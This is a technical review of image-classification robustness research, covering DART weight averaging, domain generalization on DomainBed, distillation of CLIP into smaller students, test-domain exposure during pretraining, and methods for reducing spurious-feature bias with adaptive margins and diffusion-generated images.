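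The argument does not cover a spurious cue present in every branch's data. In the example of white swans and black bears, the swans stay white after a crop, a flip or Cutout, so every branch can learn to rely on colour, and colour then survives averaging as a valid feature would. An augmentation that changes colours might weaken the cue in its own branch, but any improvement would then come from the augmentation rather than from averaging. Jain and colleagues suggest that results for spurious features follow from those for useful features and noise, but they do not derive any.

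### Accuracy on familiar kinds of data

The main CIFAR-100 experiment used WideResNet-28-10, a larger network than the one in the first table. Both DART and its baselines used a running average of the weights. The best single augmentation reached 84.20%, mixed training 85.57% and DART 86.46%. Mixed training, which is much simpler than DART, therefore accounted for 1.37 of the 2.26 points gained. On ImageNet, DART gained 0.41 points when all branches used the same augmentation and 0.14 points when they used different ones, although the baseline in the second case was half a point higher.

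DART also helped when the branches differed only in the order of their data and the randomness of training. Across five kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-100, the average gain was 0.9 points. When every branch used mixed augmentation, accuracy reached 86.13%, so 0.56 points of DART's 0.89-point gain over mixed training did not require specialist branches.

Much of the gain more likely comes from a flatter minimum, a solution where small changes to the weights do little harm. When Jain and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the average loss was 0.294 for a network trained with DART and 1.090 for one trained normally. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for flat regions directly. SAM with mixed augmentation reached 87.05% without DART and 87.26% with it. They suspect that DART adds little here because SAM already smooths the loss surface.

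DART was less accurate than the ensemble that inspired it. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller ResNet-18 network, DART reached 82.89%, compared with 82.25% for mixed training and 83.61% for the ensemble in the first table. The ensemble's three networks trained for 200 epochs each, so the ensemble used a similar amount of training compute to DART. The comparison is rough because the ensemble did not use a running average of weights.

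Two other groups developed similar methods at about the same time. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues consider PAPA-all, one version of their method, to be effectively the same algorithm as DART. When they tried to replicate DART with ResNet-18, they got 82.30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, barely above the 82.25% that Babu's group had reported for mixed training. They had to guess some settings because the code for those experiments was not public. In their tests, they found no benefit from starting the averaging late and doing it infrequently.

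Zhang and colleagues average weights from the start of training and much more often than DART does. Their optimizer, Lookaround, reached 83.16% accuracy on CIFAR-100, though they compared it with DART's published score rather than rerunning DART.

Both papers are evidence for averaging during training in general more than for DART's particular schedule. In the PAPA experiments, averaging also worked better than training a single network for longer. Ten networks trained with PAPA-all for 300 epochs were averaged into one that reached 81.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while single networks trained for 3,000 epochs reached 79.9%.

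### Accuracy on unseen domains

All these tests used new data similar to the training data. Jain and colleagues tested performance under distribution shift on DomainBed, using a ResNet-50 with and without SWAD.

| Dataset | ERM + DART | Gain over ERM | SWAD + DART | Gain over SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.5% | 1.0 | 80.3% | 1.2 |
| PACS | 87.3% | 1.8 | 88.9% | 0.8 |
| Office-Home | 70.1% | 3.6 | 71.9% | 1.3 |
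| Terra Incognita | 48.7% | 2.6 | 51.3% | 1.3 |
| DomainNet | 45.8% | 4.9 | 47.1% | 0.6 |
| Average | 66.1% | 2.8 | 67.9% | 1.0 |

Without SWAD, DART averaged less than the 66.9% that SWAD alone reached with a single training run. DART with SWAD had the same average as FRR with SWAD, but its gains were more even, with an improvement on all five datasets.

DART used more computation than the baselines in this comparison because the baseline results came from earlier papers. In a check on Office-Home, SWAD's accuracy levelled off early and did not catch up with DART's when SWAD was trained for longer.

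*A Re-Parameterized Vision Transformer (ReVT) for Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2023) applies weight averaging to models that label every pixel of an image. Each model trains with its own augmentations, and their weights are averaged only once, after training. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested averaging weights from different points in a single training run, using seven architectures and datasets. They found that it made training significantly faster, but their benchmark was not about distribution shift.

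DART gives every branch the same weight, which may also be a limitation. In a CIFAR-100 test, tuning the proportions raised accuracy only from 86.24% to 86.33%. The choice could matter more under distribution shift, when one branch's training data may resemble the new domain more closely than the others' do, but finding good proportions would require some information about that domain. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies how to choose averaging weights adaptively and proposes reweighting an ensemble's outputs after the data change as one application.

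### The 2024 reruns

In 2024, Babu's group tested DART again as a baseline for a new method in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification*. Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and used SWAD throughout. They started from either ImageNet-pretrained weights or the weights of CLIP's image encoder. They also tested MIRO, which keeps a model's features close to those of the pretrained model.

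| Method, with SWAD | Average from ImageNet weights | Average from CLIP weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.00% | 70.47% |
| DART | 71.86% | 73.06% |
| MIRO | 71.35% | 76.66% |

DART's one-point gain with ResNet-50 did not carry over to training from ImageNet weights. In that setting, DART was about two points better than ordinary fine-tuning on DomainNet but three points worse on VLCS, and it brought no gain on average.

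DART gained 2.6 points on average when training started from CLIP weights, mostly because accuracy on Terra Incognita rose from 42.9% to 51.2%. MIRO gained 6.2 points, although it had not helped with ImageNet weights. MIRO probably gained more because CLIP's features were worth preserving, and fine-tuning damaged them in ways that averaging could only partly repair.

The two methods may still complement each other. In the 2023 paper, Jain and colleagues combined them on Office-Home, starting from CLIP weights. Adding DART to MIRO with SWAD raised the score from 84.80% to 87.37%. The 2024 comparison tested them only separately. By then the group was citing the "enormous expense" of training several diverse models as a drawback of this family of methods.

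## Robustness and bias taken from large pretrained models

DART has to train several branches to produce one robust classifier. In a 2024 paper, Addepalli and colleagues instead tried to reuse the robustness of CLIP, which was already trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. A classifier built on a pretrained model can also inherit its biases. Babu's group studied this problem in separate work.

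### Text as a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption, and lowers it between the embeddings of that image and the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

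A trained CLIP can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes "a photo of a {class}" for each class, and CLIP picks the class *c* whose text embedding *T*(*c*) is most similar to the image embedding *I*:

prediction = argmax over *c* of cos(*I*, *T*(*c*))

The text embeddings therefore act as the weights of a linear head. To measure how much they contribute to CLIP's robustness, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed and replaced the text embeddings with averages of image embeddings. They tested these alternatives on four DomainBed datasets, leaving out DomainNet.

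| What represents each class | Average accuracy on the test domains |
|---|---|
| Text: "a photo of a {class}" | 73.7% |
| Text that names the training domains, averaged | 74.4% |
| All training images of the class, averaged | 58.2% |
| The 10 training images most similar to the test image, averaged | 71.1% |
| All test-domain images of the class, averaged | 69.8% |
| The 10 test-domain images most similar to the test image, averaged | 89.1% |

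The authors infer that the robustness lies in the text embeddings. CLIP's training captions often include details, as in "a brown cat sitting on a sofa", so the image encoder has to represent colour and pose as well as the animal. The text "a photo of a cat" leaves out the colour and pose.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. Using only the ten most similar training images recovered most of the lost accuracy, with the same encoder and no text. Much of the robustness must therefore be in the image embeddings, and a plain class average makes poor use of it. The gap between text and averaged training images also varied widely. On VLCS, text scored 82.1% and averaged images 48.2%, but on the wildlife pictures of Terra Incognita both scored about 34%.

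### Fine-tuning CLIP towards its own text

The first method, VL2V-SD (Vision-Language to Vision Self-Distillation), is for users who have CLIP's weights. A student copy of the image encoder learns from the original, the teacher, while the text encoder stays frozen. For *n* training images, the loss is:

*L* = −(1/2*n*) Σ [cos(*I*ₛ, *T*ᵧ) + cos(*I*ₛ, *I*ₜ)]

Here *I*ₛ and *I*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's embeddings of the same image, and *T*ᵧ is the text embedding of its correct class. The first term pulls the student's embedding towards the text embedding, and the second keeps it near the teacher's. Because the terms have equal weight, the sum is highest when *I*ₛ points halfway between *T*ᵧ and *I*ₜ. The text embeddings remain the classifier.

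With SWAD, VL2V-SD averaged 77.73% on the five DomainBed datasets, compared with 76.66% for MIRO. CLIP scored 70.60% without fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning did not improve on that.

VL2V-SD's lead over MIRO depends on SWAD. In the supplement, Addepalli and colleagues report that VL2V-SD's average accuracy fell to 72.73% without SWAD, mainly because its accuracy on Terra Incognita dropped from 58.5% to 41.2%. MIRO did better without SWAD, averaging 76.32% according to the supplement, or 73.7% when its five scores are averaged directly.

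### Learning from a black-box model

The second method assumes that a vendor owns the large model and charges for each query. A client can send images and texts and receive embeddings, but cannot see the weights. The client has perhaps 10,000 labelled images and wants its own classifier to avoid paying for every prediction.

The usual approach is knowledge distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the true labels. Here it did not help. The student averaged 71.84% on unseen domains, compared with 72.00% for fine-tuning without a teacher.

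VL2V-ADiP (Align, Distill, Predict) uses the embeddings themselves. The student starts from ImageNet weights, so its features initially have no relation to CLIP's and may not even have the same length. Training it to match CLIP straight away would damage what it already knows. The method therefore has three stages:

1. **Align.** Freeze the student's backbone and train only a linear projection that maps its features into CLIP's embedding space. The loss is the one above, with the projected features in place of *I*ₛ.
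2. **Distill.** Freeze the projection and train the backbone with the same loss.
3. **Predict.** Use CLIP's text embeddings as the head, without training them.

VL2V-ADiP averaged 75.48%, ahead of 73.97% for RISE, another method that distils CLIP using text. Over three runs with different random seeds, VL2V-ADiP averaged 75.41% and fine-tuning averaged 71.51%, with standard deviations of about half a point, so the improvement is not due to chance.

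| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights | VL2V-ADiP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.5% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| VLCS | 82.3% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Office-Home | 82.4% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 34.1% | 50.1% | 55.4% |
| DomainNet | 57.7% | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| Average | 70.6% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

The student beat its teacher on average, but nearly 90% of that advantage came from Terra Incognita, where CLIP is weak and the labelled wildlife pictures help a lot. The teacher was slightly better on PACS and VLCS.

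This student was a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as CLIP's image encoder, so it would save the client query fees but little computation. Smaller students improved less over fine-tuning, by 2.8 points for a transformer a quarter of the size and 1.5 for a ResNet-50, compared with 3.5 for the ViT-B/16. On PACS, the ResNet-50 did worse than it did with fine-tuning.

The authors then changed one part of the method at a time, again averaging over four datasets.

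| Version | In-domain accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.7% | 79.5% |
| Align and distill stages merged | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Text term only | 91.9% | 75.2% |
| Image term only | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| Head fine-tuned afterwards | 93.1% | 77.2% |
| Whole network fine-tuned afterwards | 93.4% | 76.5% |

Merging the first two stages lowered OOD accuracy by 6.3 points, which supports the argument for aligning first. In the last two rows, further training with the ordinary classification loss raised in-domain accuracy by up to 0.6 points but lowered OOD accuracy by two to three points, so a client who checked only in-domain accuracy would choose the worse model.

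### Are the test domains really unseen?

DomainBed's rules keep the test domain out of fine-tuning, but they cannot keep it out of CLIP's pretraining, which used images from the web, where clip art and cartoons are common. If CLIP has learned from thousands of cartoon dogs, cartoons are not a new domain for it.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and applied it to LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images chosen in different ways.

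| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |

CLIP models trained without renditions lost almost half their accuracy on them but remained about as accurate on photographs. The rendition tests included five of DomainNet's six domains. The models were small and trained on LAION, and OpenAI's training data for its own CLIP models are not public, but the gap stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million training images.

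VL2V-SD and MIRO both started from CLIP, so any exposure CLIP had to the test domains during pretraining helped both. The comparison between VL2V-ADiP and fine-tuning from ImageNet weights is less even, because only VL2V-ADiP had a teacher that had probably trained on pictures like those in the test domains. Its gain of 3.5 points is real and useful to a client, but part of it may come from the teacher's exposure to those domains.

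The results for single domains fit this reading. VL2V-ADiP gained 6.1 points over fine-tuning on PACS cartoons and 5.9 on DomainNet's infographics, and both kinds of image are common on the web. It gained nothing on DomainNet's crude quick drawings, where both methods scored 21.3%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute most of the small gains to the test domain being similar to a training domain, but that explanation hardly applies to quick drawings.

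In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between each test image's embedding and the text embedding of its correct class before any fine-tuning. This similarity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking picture. They then removed the DomainBed images with the highest and lowest similarity, many of which had wrong labels or the class name written in the picture, and split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned images.

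| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6% | 53.7% | 74.9% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Some of the gap between the columns comes from the split itself, which selects images that are hard for CLIP. Even training on the test domain, the upper bound, left a gap of 15 points. But VL2V-SD was 22 points below that upper bound on poorly aligned images and only 9 points below it on the others. It had gained 5.6 points over CLIP before fine-tuning on the poorly aligned images and 2.6 on the others, in each case about a fifth of the distance from CLIP to the upper bound.

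VL2V-SD also no longer ranked first in this retest, which used a CLIP model trained on LAION. It was level with MIRO and three points behind CLIPood, a fine-tuning method for which Babu's group had measured only 71.55%, even with SWAD. VL2V-SD's 44.4% on Terra Incognita is close to the group's own result without SWAD, so the retest may have run it without SWAD. CLIPood's higher score is harder to explain and suggests that rankings on this benchmark depend heavily on the starting weights and settings.

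In the same comparison, the best methods left little room for improvement on two of the five datasets. They matched the model trained on the test domain on PACS and beat it on Office-Home. Terra Incognita left far more room for improvement than any other dataset. CLIPood had the best result there, 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for training on the test domain. Zero-shot CLIP scored 33.2%, so this was also the largest gain over zero-shot CLIP in the comparison.

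Large-scale pretraining does not remove spurious features either. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that researchers had usually built their tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which favours CLIP. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of animals against common backgrounds and against plausible but unusual ones. CLIP models did notably worse on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet models were less affected. This test may favour ImageNet models in turn, since it captures cues that CLIP models learn. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers on another set of spurious cues. But CLIP did much worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane", and any method that uses its text embeddings as a head could inherit this weakness.

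### Bias in a frozen encoder

Many users of large models train only a small classifier on top of features they cannot change. In *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks* (2024), Basu, Mallick and Babu studied what happens when the data for that classifier are biased. They first compared two frozen encoders on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. One was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the other was ViT-H, a far larger transformer pretrained on the SWAG dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

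| Training data for the classifier | Worst-group accuracy, ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Original Waterbirds | 38.9% | 88.0% |
| Without birds on the "wrong" background | 18.2% | 80.1% |
| Equal numbers in every group | 83.6% | 92.4% |

With ViT-H, the classifier was robust even when every training picture had the expected background. But with the same encoder, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7% on CelebA's hair-colour task, where most blond people in the data are women. A strong encoder can therefore be robust to one spurious feature but not to another.

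The last row also shows that the ResNet-18's features contained enough information to recognize the birds. The classifier on top gave too much weight to the background, as in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. Balancing the data solves this only if the spurious feature is known.

The authors' remedy needs no labels for the spurious feature in the training data. It first makes the bias worse in order to locate it:

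1. **Amplify the bias.** Place an adapter, a small network with one hidden layer, between the frozen encoder and the classifier. Train both with very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The network then fits the common groups and gives up on the rare ones.
2. **Cluster the features.** Group the training images by the biased adapter's features. One cluster might consist mostly of birds on land.
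3. **Set the margins.** In each cluster, give every class a margin of 1 minus its share of the images. If 95% of a cluster are landbirds, landbirds get a margin of 0.05 and waterbirds 0.95.
4. **Train a new adapter and classifier.** During training, add each class's margin to the angle between the image's features and that class's weights.

A larger angle means a lower score. In the example, for a waterbird on land, the margin adds 0.95 radians, about 54 degrees, to the waterbird angle, while the landbird score is barely reduced. The network can classify the picture correctly only by moving its features much closer to the waterbird direction. The margins make the task easier for landbirds in the same cluster, so those images influence training less. The method also adds random noise to the margins because the clusters only roughly match the real groups.

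With the frozen ResNet-18, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.9% to 80.3% on Waterbirds and from 27.2% to 81.6% on CelebA. The best existing method tested, Contrastive Adapter, reached 67.6% and 78.4%, and took 34 minutes to train on Waterbirds, compared with one minute for the adaptive-margin method. The adaptive margins were essential, since a constant margin of 0.5 gave only 55.8% and 34.4%, and using the clusters just to reweight the ordinary loss gave 70.2% and 69.4%.

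The method works only if the encoder shares the dataset's bias. Otherwise the first step has no bias to amplify, and the clusters do not separate the groups. On Waterbirds with ViT-H, the method scored 89.2%, slightly below the 91.1% for ordinary training in that comparison. But a biased encoder does not guarantee success. On CelebA with ViT-H, where ordinary training did badly, it reached 62.9%, compared with 82.2% for Contrastive Adapter.

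The condition is hard to check in advance without bias labels. The paper suggests looking for a large gap between training and validation accuracy, but ordinary overfitting could also cause one. The method's settings were also chosen on a small validation set with equal numbers from every group. This set has no group labels, but somebody must have known the groups to balance it, so the method depends on such knowledge more than it first appears. Dwivedi (2026) also clusters the features of a deliberately biased network and uses the clusters as substitute bias labels.

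### Generating the missing pictures

Reweighting can do little when the training data contains almost no examples of the rare groups. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create more images of these groups. Unlike the margin method, this one requires group labels.

They generated 5,000 pictures for each group and kept the 75% that CLIP rated most suitable. They trained a ResNet-50 on this balanced set, then froze its backbone and retrained only the last layer on the real data, because retraining the whole network could have brought the bias back.

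Stable Diffusion often put waterbirds on water even when the prompt specified land, so the researchers fine-tuned it on the real pictures of each group. In the most elaborate version, Clustered DreamBooth, they divided each group into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tuned a separate generator on each cluster. They compared it with Group-DRO, which trains on real data and minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group. In the severe versions of the datasets, 99.9% of the training pictures follow the spurious correlation.

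| Dataset (worst-group accuracy) | ERM | Group-DRO | Unmodified Stable Diffusion | Clustered DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 74.6% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds, severe | 29.0% | 23.5% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 76.4% | 84.1% |
| CelebA, severe | 31.7% | 27.2% | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 81.6% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| UTKFace, severe | 31.0% | 30.5% | 67.8% | 60.5% |

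Group-DRO was better throughout on the original datasets and needs no image generator, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the severe versions. If Waterbirds keeps its 4,795 training pictures, 0.1% of them is about five, too few to learn from. According to the paper's text, older methods lost over 60 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, but one of them, SELF, lost only 38 on CelebA (from 83.9% to 45.6%).

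The generator can produce kinds of images that are missing from the dataset, because it was trained on far more images. For the severe version of CelebA, generators fine-tuned on blond women produced blond men when given a different prompt. This relies on Stable Diffusion having already learned to depict blond men in pretraining, much as VL2V-ADiP relies on CLIP having been trained on cartoons.

The approach failed on the severe version of UTKFace, a face dataset where the task is to predict gender and the spurious feature is age. When models fine-tuned on boys generated girls, and models fine-tuned on women generated men, many of the pictures were irrelevant or unrealistic. All the fine-tuned generators did worse there than unmodified Stable Diffusion. The paper leaves this problem for future work.
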